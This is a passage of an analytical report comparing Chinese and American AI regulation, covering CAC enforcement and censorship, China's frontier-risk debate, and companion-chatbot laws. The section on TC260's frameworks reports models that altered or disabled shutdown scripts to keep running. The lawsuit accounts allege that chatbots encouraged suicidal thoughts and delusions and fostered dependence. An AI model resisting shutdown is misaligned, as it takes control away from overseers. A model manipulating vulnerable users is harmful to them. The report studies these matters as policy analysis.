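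The most important AI provision in the Chinese draft is a ban on offering minors virtual companions or virtual relatives. It would add to the companion chatbot measures that took effect in July. Zheng Ning, a law professor at the Communication University of China, says virtual intimacy can foster emotional attachments in children, disrupt their real friendships, and encourage addiction and reckless spending. The ban is stricter than the American KIDS Act, which would only have chatbots suggest breaks.

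A ban is easier to understand than a duty of care and gives companies less room to dispute what it requires. It also denies lonely teenagers any benefit they might get from such a service. The state-run China Daily quotes three experts who all praise the draft and no critics, so its report is a poor guide to what Chinese parents or companies think. The comment period closed on 17 October. The final text could be milder than the draft, as it was with the generative AI rules in 2023.

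The draft also faces the age-check problem that troubles American lawmakers. China has an answer that the United States lacks, a planned national digital ID, with the CAC leading the planning. Singer and Sheehan expect the ID to give companies less information about their users and the government much more. A platform could check a user's age without keeping a copy of an identity card, which meets part of the privacy objection. But the state would hold the records, and many people would find that worse.

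### Victim protection and political censorship

The CAC is also China's internet censor, and it controls political speech with the same staff, platforms and penalties. In autumn 2025 it ran a campaign against "pessimistic and negative sentiments". Within a week, platforms had banned four influencers with tens of millions of followers each and removed their posts, according to Global Voices' *China’s Cyberspace Administration is suppressing ‘pessimistic and negative sentiments’ online* (2025). The crackdown also silenced people who recommended a frugal, unambitious life.

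Sometimes a single campaign serves both purposes. A campaign before the Spring Festival in February 2026 targeted AI misuse, misinformation and the "malicious incitement of negative sentiments" together, as Jiang (2026) reports in *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation*. To meet the campaign's goals, a local official could delete both a cloned voice and a pessimistic post about unemployment.

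Censorship also applies to the models themselves. The advocacy group Human Rights in China, or HRIC (2026), finds that developers increasingly build political requirements into how they design and run AI systems. TC260's tests support this finding, since a chatbot can fail them by answering political questions it should refuse. According to Singer and Sheehan, though, a chatbot's slip about Taiwan or the Tiananmen protests worries the party less than a viral post would, because only one user sees it. They think this may help explain why officials have eased the rules on chatbots somewhat.

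Still, much of what the CAC enforces protects identifiable people in ways that have little to do with politics. Consent rules for altered faces and voices protect the people whose faces and voices are used. Removing undressing tools helps women and girls, and action against pornographic chatbot characters helps children. The ban on unfair personalised prices helps shoppers.

Other targets have no victim in this sense. One group of accounts targeted in the 2026 campaign had used AI to rework two classic novels, *Journey to the West* and *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, with changed characters and lurid plots. These stories depict no living person. A reader might find them tasteless, but in restricting them the state is enforcing its own view of how people should treat the national culture. The duty to spread "positive energy" is the same kind of rule.

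Much of the system both protects the public and helps the government control speech. Real-name registration helps the police find people who make fake nudes, but also people who mock officials. Removing fake disaster videos prevents panic, but it also lets the authorities decide which reports of a disaster are true.

A separate drive to label staged short videos shows how hard it is to distinguish protecting the public from protecting the government. The drive, which isn't specifically about AI, led platforms to remove about 241,000 videos in two months, according to CCTV News' *中央网信办从严处置一批短视频内容标注不规范的账号和平台* (2026). Some accounts had passed off actors as a sick child's family asking for donations, defrauding anyone who gave money. But the CAC also faulted accounts for stirring up social anxiety. Some of these had staged scenes of a poor single father delivering food with his child beside him,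 the kind of story that embarrasses a government even when it is true.

The published totals don't show how much of the work serves each purpose. The CAC reports 5.6 million deleted items for the second phase of the 2026 campaign, but it doesn't separate fake nudes from frightening cartoons or reworked novels. The figure therefore doesn't show how well China protects victims.

### Can other countries borrow the protections?

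Supporters of the Chinese rules can reply that other countries are free to copy the protective parts and leave out the rest. This is plainly true of many of the rules. Without listing forbidden opinions, a law can require labels on AI-made video, consent before an app clones a voice, or a switch that turns off personalised feeds.

A regulator could adapt even TC260's tests by keeping the random samples and pass marks and replacing the political questions with ones about suicide, eating disorders or sexual content involving children. The limit on wrongful refusals would also be worth copying, because a chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide at all may fail the teenagers who most need to talk about it.

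The enforcement is harder to copy. Chinese platforms delete millions of items within months because the CAC can punish or close them, and they have little hope of beating it in court. An American agency that ordered deletions on this scale would soon face First Amendment challenges and would probably lose many of them. Mandatory filing also carries a risk in any country, because officials who can delay a chatbot over its safety record can also delay it over the political views it expresses. Published tests and a right to appeal to an independent court would reduce that risk but slow the process, so a country that adopted China's rules with those safeguards should expect to remove less than China does and to take longer.

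## China's debate about frontier risk

Some of China's best-known scientists and former officials worry about frontier risk, and TC260 has described it in growing detail. But the country's filing system does little to address it, and very little of this concern has been written into law.

### From a few scientists to the Bletchley summit

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces Chinese concern about frontier risk to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. In 2019 Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, led the drafting of principles calling for safe and controllable AI. In 2021 an advisory body to the science ministry, chaired by Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, published ethical norms that included keeping AI under human control at all times. The binding rules of those years, however, dealt with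 news feeds and deepfakes.

In 2023 Chinese experts began to speak publicly alongside Western ones. That May several signed a one-sentence statement, published by the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In November the British government invited China to its summit on frontier risk at Bletchley Park, despite criticism at home. China signed the summit's declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

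Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, at the summit. Chinese experts wanted a counterpart, and groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed to become it. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets policy for the next five years, adopted the goal of an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". The decision listed AI safety alongside pandemics and cybersecurity but did not specify which AI risks it meant. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations.

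### What CnAISDA can and cannot do

In February 2025, Fu Ying announced the counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), at a side event of the Paris AI summit. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry.

CnAISDA can represent China in talks with those institutes outside the United Nations, China's usual preferred forum for discussing AI. It can also advise the Chinese government, but it cannot order a company to do anything, and in mid-2025 it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own. The British institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. Some CnAISDA members run their own tests of whether models give advice on making dangerous chemicals, though Singer and colleagues find the quality of these tests sometimes unclear. American researchers face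 legal obstacles to working with the Beijing academy, which is on a US trade blacklist.

The association's stated aims are more ambitious than those of many of its foreign counterparts. A document from its launch proposes warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". When France and India announced their own institutes a month earlier, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control.

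CnAISDA's founders seem to believe what they say about AI risk. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist who has won the Turing Award, his field's highest honour, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated". The government's motives are less clear. Singer and colleagues think it backed CnAISDA largely to gain a place in global discussions.

### The 2025 framework on weapons and loss of control

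TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, covers nearly thirty risks. It warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, and that terrorists could obtain that knowledge through models that look up outside documents as they answer. One proposed remedy is to keep sensitive material out of the training data, but that would do little about the documents a model looks up, so developers would also need other safeguards.

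To prevent loss of control, the framework recommends that people make the final decision at critical stages and that developers build in "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. These controls work only if the system does not block them. TC260 acknowledged this problem a year later in version 3.0, which cites reports of models that altered or disabled shutdown scripts to keep working.

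Both versions are only guidance, but they may still matter. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. TC260 published a plan for standards within four months of its first framework, and some were in force by the following September, but these covered the labelling of AI-made content, which mainly protects against near-term harm.

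The 2026 version goes further on frontier risk, warning that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and that people may be unable to foresee or control the results. It also calls for work on shared rules for catastrophic risks. Yet in the same passage TC260 describes promoting innovation as the top priority.

### Has any of this become binding?

As of early December 2026, China appears to have no law requiring frontier developers to test for catastrophic misuse or loss of control. The rules that come closest fall short in different ways.

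| Measure | Relevance to frontier risk | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics review rules, 2023 | Review of some AI projects during research and development | Binding |
| Cybersecurity Law, amended in 2025 | A clause on AI | Binding, but with no new duties under that clause |
| Frameworks 2.0 and 3.0 | Weapons, loss of control, AI agents | Advisory |
| Legislation and standards discussed in November 2026 | Safety from development to deployment | Not yet in force |

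The ethics rules come closest, because they can apply before a product exists. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, noted in 2023 that the rules cover only certain AI applications. An ethics review is also different from testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

The amended Cybersecurity Law added AI to one of China's main technology statutes, but AI Safety in China found no new binding duties in the AI clause. A standard on responding to AI emergencies barely addressed frontier risk. China's first national standards on AI security, completed earlier in 2025, also concentrated on current harms. TC260 has published a report on the dangers of AI agents and included a risk-management framework for them in its 2026 guidance, but neither binds developers.

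In November 2026 an official at China's economic planning agency described planned laws on data, computing power and algorithms, and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of news reports. Such rules could cover models that a company trains and uses only internally, which the filing system largely leaves alone. The reports did not include the text of the rules or a starting date.

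### The scholars' draft laws

Chinese legal scholars have already written the kind of comprehensive law that the government keeps postponing. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a collection of expert comments, compares three drafts. They differ most on who should pay when AI causes harm:

- The draft from the China University of Political Science and Law would make a company that supplies an underlying model liable if it knew, or should have known, of misuse. Open-source models would get exemptions.
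- The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would make AI providers prove that they were not at fault, and would hold developers liable for failures such as inadequate safety testing.
- Nanjing University would divide liability among everyone involved, according to their fault, their control over the system and their contribution to the harm.

The Academy's draft offers the most to people worried about frontier risk. It would require companies to set up whistleblower channels, and a company that punished an employee for reporting a safety concern would owe at least twelve months' wages. Providers of AI agents would have to let users withdraw an agent's authority and stop it. These powers would help with an ordinary malfunction, but less with an agent that hides what it is doing.

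AI Safety in China reports that a senior legal scholar called for faster work on a comprehensive law and for giving the central government power to pause the development or use of AI systems that pose existential risks. The proposed power resembles the suspension power in the American FRONTIER Act, which is not law either.

Academic drafts sometimes influence Chinese legislation. A group led by Zhang Xinbao of Renmin University drafted a personal information law in 2019, and the law China adopted in 2021 somewhat resembles it. But AI legislation may not follow the same path soon. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observes that much of the academic debate seems to have had little influence on policy, and that the CAC has not rushed to add binding rules since those on generative AI.

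### What Chinese experts want from Washington

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 ended with an agreement to start a government dialogue on AI, and prominent Chinese experts said what they thought the dialogue should cover. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects their views, which are not official policy.

Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risk at the Munich Security Conference in February. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Fu's centre at Tsinghua, considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and prefers narrow projects, such as exchanges on testing methods and joint or parallel exercises. Xiao worries about terrorists or criminals gaining cyber and biological abilities. Another fear is that one country might mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack, which is a reason for the two governments to have a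 way to talk during an incident.

Sun Chenghao, from the same centre, wants other nuclear powers to join a 2024 agreement between the two presidents that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Sun also wants to turn that general promise into detailed procedures. Sun thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so governments would have to agree on which uses are unacceptable.

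Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai sets three conditions for cooperation: both sides must share information, the agenda must stay limited to serious risks, and poorer countries must have a say. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), an influential foreign policy think tank, focuses more on the scale of the danger. In its essay, CICIR warns that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and argues that only China and the United States have the means to lead a global response.

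Sun and Cai both include near-term harms as well as loss of control. Sun's list of cross-border risks includes deepfakes, runaway agents and terrorist misuse. Cai lists AI-enabled fraud, cyberattacks and nuclear command, and also wants the two countries to exchange methods for detecting deepfakes. Both seem to choose topics partly because one country can't deal with them alone. By that standard, fraud belongs on the agenda even though no single scam is a catastrophe, because fraud gangs, like hackers, can operate from abroad.

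These five experts do not represent the full range of Chinese opinion. Fu's centre has held talks with American think tanks for years, so its staff have professional reasons to favour more talks. None of the five can make commitments for the government.

### Safety as containment

Others in China see American warnings about AI as an attempt to hold China back. They found ample support for this view in Amodei's September essay, which called for slowing AI development and keeping advanced chips from China. According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the world.

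Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied two days later that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run newspaper *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". In a separate dispute over whether Chinese companies had copied abilities from American models, the Commerce Ministry accused the United States of seeking a monopoly on AI.

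The complaint about containment is partly right, because Amodei openly wants to preserve the American lead and a shared slowdown would do that. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. Supporters of such restrictions argue that a secure lead would give American companies time to be careful, but Beijing has little reason to find that reassuring.

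But Chinese officials evidently think the danger is real. On 14 September, the day Guo spoke, TC260 published its own warning about AI that improves itself. The same document lists foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they can cut off chips and software. Officials in Beijing can therefore believe both that advanced AI is dangerous and that Americans exploit the danger. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) identifies the obstacle to agreement as Beijing's desire for an equal part in setting the standards. Cai similarly rejects any arrangement in which Washington alone defines how to assess the risks.

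Open models make the suspicion worse. Many of China's leading developers let anyone download their models, so a rule against releasing dangerous ones could hurt them more than it would hurt American companies that keep theirs private. Fu Ying argued in 2025 that openness makes faults easier to find, but conceded that it may also make models easier to misuse. Cai warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open models.

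TC260 is less comfortable with open models than this argument might suggest. Its 2025 framework warned that they make it easier for criminals to train malicious models. The 2026 version adds that users can remove an open model's safeguards, and that developers cannot repair every copy in circulation. It also criticises closed models, because outsiders cannot properly inspect their safety rules. Much the same facts about open models worry Americans such as Amodei, but TC260 draws a different conclusion. For open models, the 2025 framework proposed only better assessment of inherited flaws, a response that Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

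Some Chinese developers have nevertheless become more cautious. In autumn 2026, headlines in *AI Safety in China* reported a staged release of the GLM-5.3 model and curbs on using the Kimi model for cyberattacks.

### Chinese reactions to Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos, its model for finding security flaws, and both Chinese camps used the decision to support their arguments. CICIR cited the model as evidence that AI risks had become a global problem. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, put more emphasis on competition and predicted that the winners would be those who first used AI agents to build new attack and defence systems.

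The Chinese government said little in public, but one ChinaFile contributor reports that officials tried to get access to Mythos and failed. The refusal was prudent, but it left Chinese defenders without a tool that selected organisations elsewhere were using to repair their software. Beijing can therefore see a safety measure as containment, whatever its purpose, and companies like 360 have a stronger reason to build an equivalent. Both reactions take the model's power seriously, so Mythos may have convinced more people in China of the danger without making them more supportive of restraint.

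### Is the concern meant for foreigners?

Sceptics suspect that Beijing talks about catastrophe mainly to impress foreigners or to create a chance to complain about export controls. CnAISDA fits that suspicion fairly well. It debuted in Paris, and in mid-2025 its website seemed to exist only in English. Its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name reverses the order. China also sent a delegation led by diplomats rather than technical experts to the only round of AI talks with the Biden administration in 2024.

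Although TC260 publishes its frameworks in English, Sheehan and Singer conclude that the 2025 version was primarily for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. TC260 released that version at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before a United Nations meeting where it could have had a foreign audience. Xinhua reports that the 2026 version came out at the opening of the same annual event.

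Local policies and company practices also suggest concern within China. In 2023 Shanghai and Guangdong adopted policies that between them covered model testing and early warning of risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, later signed a set of domestic safety commitments. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results, which suggests that the testing is not meant to impress foreigners.

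China's top leaders have taken up the subject too. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's leading decision-making body, held only its second study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

Such language is hard to interpret because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee 2026), an analysis for an American think tank, gives the example of an essay on six kinds of AI risk that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published in a Chinese cybersecurity magazine in September 2026. Chen began with political security and the danger that a fake video of a senior leader could cause unrest. A call for "AI safety" from an official like Chen may therefore be more about protecting the party than preventing an engineered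 epidemic.

The TC260 frameworks are better evidence because they name biological weapons and models that resist shutdown. They show that specialists close to the government take frontier risk seriously, but not that the government's leaders rank it highly. According to AI Safety in China, one state-affiliated think tank rated loss of control a medium-to-low priority. Lee finds that the people most worried about it have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries.

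The sceptics are therefore right about much of CnAISDA's purpose, but they are wrong to dismiss the whole debate as a performance. The laws and standards now in preparation will show more clearly whether the government takes frontier risk seriously. Requiring Chinese developers to check models for dangerous abilities before using them internally would slow their work and raise their costs, and a government interested only in its image abroad would have little reason to do so.

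## Companion chatbots under Chinese and American rules

China is still preparing its rules on frontier risk, but it turned a draft on companion chatbots into binding measures in less than four months. New York and California already had laws on the same products. Officials in both countries are responding to the same harm, and partly to the same death, so companion chatbots are a good test of which system protects children better.

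### Deaths, lawsuits and a Chinese survey

Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, after the suicide of her son, Sewell Setzer, a teenager in Florida. She alleged that he became deeply attached to one of the characters and that it subtly encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Garcia later testified for California's first chatbot law, according to the office of Senator Steve Padilla, the law's author. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) reports that Chinese policy experts also often cite the case. The parties had settled by early 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot contributed to the death.

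California's second law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself in 2025 and whose parents blame ChatGPT. The chatbot mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times more often than Adam did, according to the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks (2026). The count is less informative than it looks because chatbots write much longer messages than their users, and some of the mentions may have urged Adam to get help. A more serious allegation is that ChatGPT presented itself as the only one who could understand Adam's pain. Another lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the delusions of a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself, so adults may be at risk too.

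These cases show how chatbots might do harm, but not how often they do. The best-known Chinese figures come from a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors by the China Youth and Children Research Center. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that over 60% had used AI and more than 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI and not with real people. That is about 1,700 children if the 20% refers to everyone surveyed, or about 1,000 if it refers only to those who had used AI. Either number is worrying, though children who gave this answer may still have friends.

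Nearly one in five American adolescents and young adults have asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 91.7% of them found the advice helpful, according to a study in the medical journal *JAMA* cited in Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*. Their mental health may not have improved, but a rule that drove all these users away from chatbots could also do harm.

### China's measures

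The CAC and four other agencies issued the measures on 10 April 2026, with effect from 15 July. The measures cover services for the Chinese public that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication and keep up an emotional exchange over time. They exclude customer service bots, work assistants and study tools that don't do this. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) says the measures are unlikely to reach providers based abroad.

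Under the final text, a provider may not offer minors a virtual partner, a virtual relative or any similar intimate relationship. It needs a parent's consent to offer other companion services to a child under 14. The provider must take effective steps to identify minors and switch them to a "minor mode" with optional time limits and regular reminders of reality. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, see an overview of the child's use, block particular characters and limit spending.

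Several duties protect users of every age. The provider must tell users that they are talking to AI, remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and stop as soon as they ask to leave. It must not pander to users in ways that make them dependent, or set out to replace their social lives. The same article bans content that conflicts with "socialist core values", so a company's child-safety staff may also have to enforce political rules.

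If a user shows extreme emotions, the chatbot must offer calming words and encourage them to seek help. If the user's life is clearly in danger, for example from self-harm, the provider must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. Users must supply such a contact when they register.

Before launch, the provider must assess the service's safety and send a report to the provincial office of the CAC. It must do so again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that the assessment exists before they list the app. Just Security points out that emotional dependence, the main target of the measures, is not one of the headings in the assessment.

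Officials can warn a company, order it to correct a fault, and stop it from registering new users. If it refuses or the case is serious, they can close the service and add a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000). The maximum fine doubles if the violation harms someone's life or health. These fines apply where no other law sets a penalty. They are trivial for a large company, so closure is the sanction that matters.

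### How the draft changed

The final measures are easier on companies than the December 2025 draft in most respects, but harder on services for minors.

| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Human-like AI that interacts emotionally | Only those with ongoing emotional interaction |
| Clear talk of self-harm | A human takes over the conversation | The provider intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact if life is in danger |
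| Training AI on users' chats | Separate consent for all chats | Separate consent for sensitive personal information |
| Virtual partners for minors | Possible with a guardian's consent | Banned |
| Imitating an older user's relatives | Banned | No specific ban |

The draft's wording, as quoted by Mayer Brown (2026), could have covered almost any chatbot, since most can discuss feelings when a user brings them up. Singer and Sheehan expected the CAC to soften the rule on training data because nearly all Chinese developers train their models on users' conversations, and it did. Training on a chat about depression probably still requires separate consent, since Chinese privacy law treats health information as sensitive.

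Dropping the human takeover saved companies a lot of money, but the legal scholar Jeremy Daum had also made a good argument against the takeover. He had warned that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private might make the crisis worse.

Some of the wording is still vague. For example, the measures don't specify whether a virtual best friend counts as an intimate relationship. Two Chinese legal scholars, Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin, criticise the unclear definitions and the crude way the measures identify vulnerable people. They would also take a user's mental state into account, which makes sense because a severely depressed adult may need more protection than a mentally healthy 17-year-old. TC260 is working on a technical standard that may settle what counts as emotional interaction.

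### California's SB 243 and New York's law

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. General chatbots such as ChatGPT may fit that definition, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* predicts uncertainty about which ones do.

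The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) gives chatbot companies some duties towards all users. A company must disclose that its chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. It must also have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, publish the details of that protocol, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

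Other duties apply only if the company knows that a user is a minor. It must then tell the user that the chatbot is AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. A company that never asks about age may not know which users are minors, so a child can easily miss these protections.

From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they made and how they handle suicidal users. People injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. The law also leaves other legal claims intact, which matters to bereaved families because a company could show every required notice and still have designed a dangerous product.

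New York's law, in force since 5 November 2025, requires companies to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to help, as Mitrani explains in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Companies must also tell users of any age that they are not talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day, so two days of violations could cost as much as the maximum fine under China's companion measures. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* notes that the law gives families no right to sue. The fines go to a suicide prevention fund.

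### Adam's Law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's second chatbot law on 10 September 2026. OpenAI supported it, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Most of the law's requirements take effect on 1 July 2027.

Companies will have to determine each user's age or treat everyone as a child. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), apps will mostly rely on an age signal from the phone's operating system. For websites, the state's proposed rules would allow face scans and identity documents but not a user's own statement of age.

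*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) limits a child to one hour per session and two hours a day with any one company's companion chatbots, unless a parent changes the settings. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from simulating romantic interest in a child, flattering the child excessively or encouraging the child to rely on them for emotional support. They will also have to assess a new chatbot's risks before releasing it and undergo independent audits. Public prosecutors can enforce the law, and a child who suffers actual harm can sue.

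Adam's Law seems to leave a gap by mistake. It deletes SB 243's special protections for minors, apparently from 1 January 2027, but the duties that replace most of them start six months later. Until July, California's chatbot laws may therefore not require break reminders for children. The general suicide protocol stays in force, and companies may choose to keep the reminders.

### The federal inquiry

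No federal law fills that gap. The KIDS Act, which would require chatbots to suggest breaks to minors, has passed only the House. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test companion chatbots, limit harm to children and inform parents. It issued the orders under its power to study an industry, which it can use without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. By the summer of 2026 the inquiry had led to no rule, settlement or enforcement action, according to Just Security.

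### A three-hour chat in Shanghai and Sacramento

Suppose a 15-year-old in Shanghai and another in Sacramento each talk to a companion chatbot for three hours and mention self-harm near the end. The table shows what the chatbot laws in each place require of the company.

| Stage | Shanghai | Sacramento, December 2026 | Sacramento, from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Safety assessment sent to the regulator | Published suicide protocol | Suicide protocol and child risk assessment |
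| Registration | Age, emergency contact, minor mode | No age check | Age check, or child protections for all |
| After one hour | No reminder | No reminder | Session ends by default |
| After two hours | Reminder about time | No reminder | Daily limit reached by default |
| After three hours | No further reminder yet | Break reminder, if the company knows the user is a minor | Beyond the default limit |
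| Mention of self-harm | Comfort and encouragement to seek help | Referral to a crisis service | Referral to a crisis service |
| Life in danger | Intervention and contact with a guardian | No further step | Parent alert or direct link to a crisis line |
| Who can act against a failure | CAC and other agencies | Injured user, through a lawsuit | Public prosecutors, the injured child or a parent |

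The Shanghai teenager doesn't need a parent's consent, which is required only for children under 14, but cannot lawfully have a virtual girlfriend or boyfriend. If the company recognises that the user is a minor, a parent can set a time limit and get alerts. The chatbot might respond to a passing mention of self-harm with only comforting words. The company has to decide when the danger is clear enough to call a parent.

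Under current California law, the chatbot must give the teenager a crisis number, but nobody has to tell the parents. The first break reminder appears as the conversation is ending, and only if the company knows the user's age. If the company fails to meet these requirements and the teenager is hurt, the family can sue. California's attorney general may also be able to act under general consumer-protection law.

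From July 2027, a teenager should not be able to chat with one company's chatbot for three hours by default, but could switch to another company's after two. Lecher reports that companies will have to alert parents to a threat of self-harm, but the text of the rules allows a direct link to a crisis line instead. If a company learns that a child has seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable.

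On paper, the Shanghai teenager is better protected from harm, while the Sacramento teenager has a better chance of compensation if harm occurs. Adam's Law will considerably narrow the gap in protection and will have stricter rules about time than China's measures do.

### What companies have done so far

Because of China's measures, companies began withdrawing companion features before the rules came into force, without officials having to fine them first. Tencent removed the companion service from its Yuanbao chatbot on 30 June. On 15 July, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen withdrew the characters that users had created, ten days after announcing it. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March and Qwen about 166 million, though only some of them used the characters.

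Some parents were relieved, but adults also lost companions they had talked to for years, including imitations of dead relatives. The measures don't forbid adults from having such companions. The companies probably found it easier to remove the feature for everyone than to identify every minor and manage every dependent adult.

Many users moved to other apps. Doubao gave people until 15 October to transfer their data to Maoxiang, another ByteDance app, which is built around such characters. Other apps also reported an influx of users and began asking for identification, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026).

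Maoxiang's minor mode is strict, leaving only four characters, all of which help with schoolwork. But the app's July privacy policy stated only that it "may" check ages, and a child can register with an adult's phone number or identity card. A commentary on the state-run news site Huanqiu had described minor modes in the spring as often a formality and easy to get around. Neither the parental controls nor the ban on virtual partners applies to a teenager who gets past the check, so much of China's advantage on paper depends on age checks, the weakest part of its protections.

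American companies have changed their products too, but the reasons are less clear. OpenAI places users it thinks are under 18 in a version of ChatGPT with less sexual, romantic and self-harm content. It may also alert linked parents or, rarely, the police when a user is in acute distress. SB 243 requires a suicide protocol and, for users known to be minors, reasonable measures against sexually explicit material, but it doesn't require companies to estimate ages or alert parents. Lawsuits, bad publicity and the prospect of stricter laws could all have contributed to the changes.

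### Prescription against liability

Singer and Sheehan describe the Chinese system as prescription and the American one as liability. Chinese officials tell companies what to build and check whether they did, while American states leave companies more choice and let people sue when something goes wrong. Singer and Sheehan think liability may work best for ongoing harm to individuals and prescription for larger threats.

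That seems too favourable to liability in cases involving suicidal children. A lawsuit comes after the injury, and the family has to show that the chatbot caused it, rather than an illness or trouble at school. If the case settles privately, the family may be paid well, but other companies may learn little from it. Still, a large claim can deter a company more than a $30,000 fine, and a family can sue even if officials take no interest in the case.

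Prescriptive rules can prevent harm before anyone is hurt, but only if officials choose the right measures. There is little evidence that a pop-up after two hours protects a child better than one after three, or that either does much good. Companies also tend to remove anything that might get them into trouble, as they did when adults lost their companions, and that could include conversations about sadness that teenagers find useful.

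Surveillance is a problem for both systems, because a company cannot detect a crisis without analysing private conversations. False alarms will be common, since most users are not in danger. As an invented example, suppose 1 million teenagers use an app and 1,000 of them are at immediate risk. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones. If every alarm led to a call, parents would get about 11 mistaken calls for each correct one.

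A call can also put a child in danger if the parent is violent. California will not require companies to alert a parent when doing so risks serious harm to the child, but China's measures have no such exception. They do require companies to protect privacy, but this offers teenagers little reassurance because the same regulator also polices political speech.

Xin Yanyan of Fudan University argues that American law treats the chatbot as a neutral tool and leaves adults and children to choose their relationships, except when suicide is at stake, while Chinese law assumes that users are vulnerable and tries to build social values into the product. This description of American law was fair for SB 243 and New York's law, but it doesn't fit Adam's Law, which restricts flattery and emotional reliance even if nobody mentions suicide.

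California is combining the two approaches, with rules and audits before release and lawsuits afterwards. That looks better than either approach alone, provided the age checks work and courts don't strike down the limits on what chatbots may say. China could get some of the same benefit by letting families enforce its companion chatbot measures themselves.

### What would settle the question

Neither country has shown that its chatbot rules reduce self-harm. The most useful evidence would come from comparing emergency treatment for self-harm among young people before and after each rule, and in places with and without one. Suicides are so rare that the effect of a good law might take years to detect in a single state's death figures.

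Researchers could compare American states because their laws start at different times. Washington's and Oregon's, for example, take effect in January 2027, and most of Adam's Law takes effect six months later. In China, researchers could follow the teenagers who lost their characters on Doubao and Qwen in July to find out whether they spent more time with friends, moved to an app with weaker safeguards or felt worse. They would need data from the companies.

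Researchers also need to know how many minors each app correctly identifies, how many crises it misses, and how often it raises a false alarm. The reports that SB 243 requires will describe companies' suicide protocols, but the only figure in them will be the number of referrals, which could rise because more people are in distress or because companies have become better at noticing it. Chinese companies must already assess users' ages and their own handling of crises. Their reports go to regulators, who may share them with other agencies, but the measures don't require anyone to publish them.

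## Why the two governments rank the harms differently

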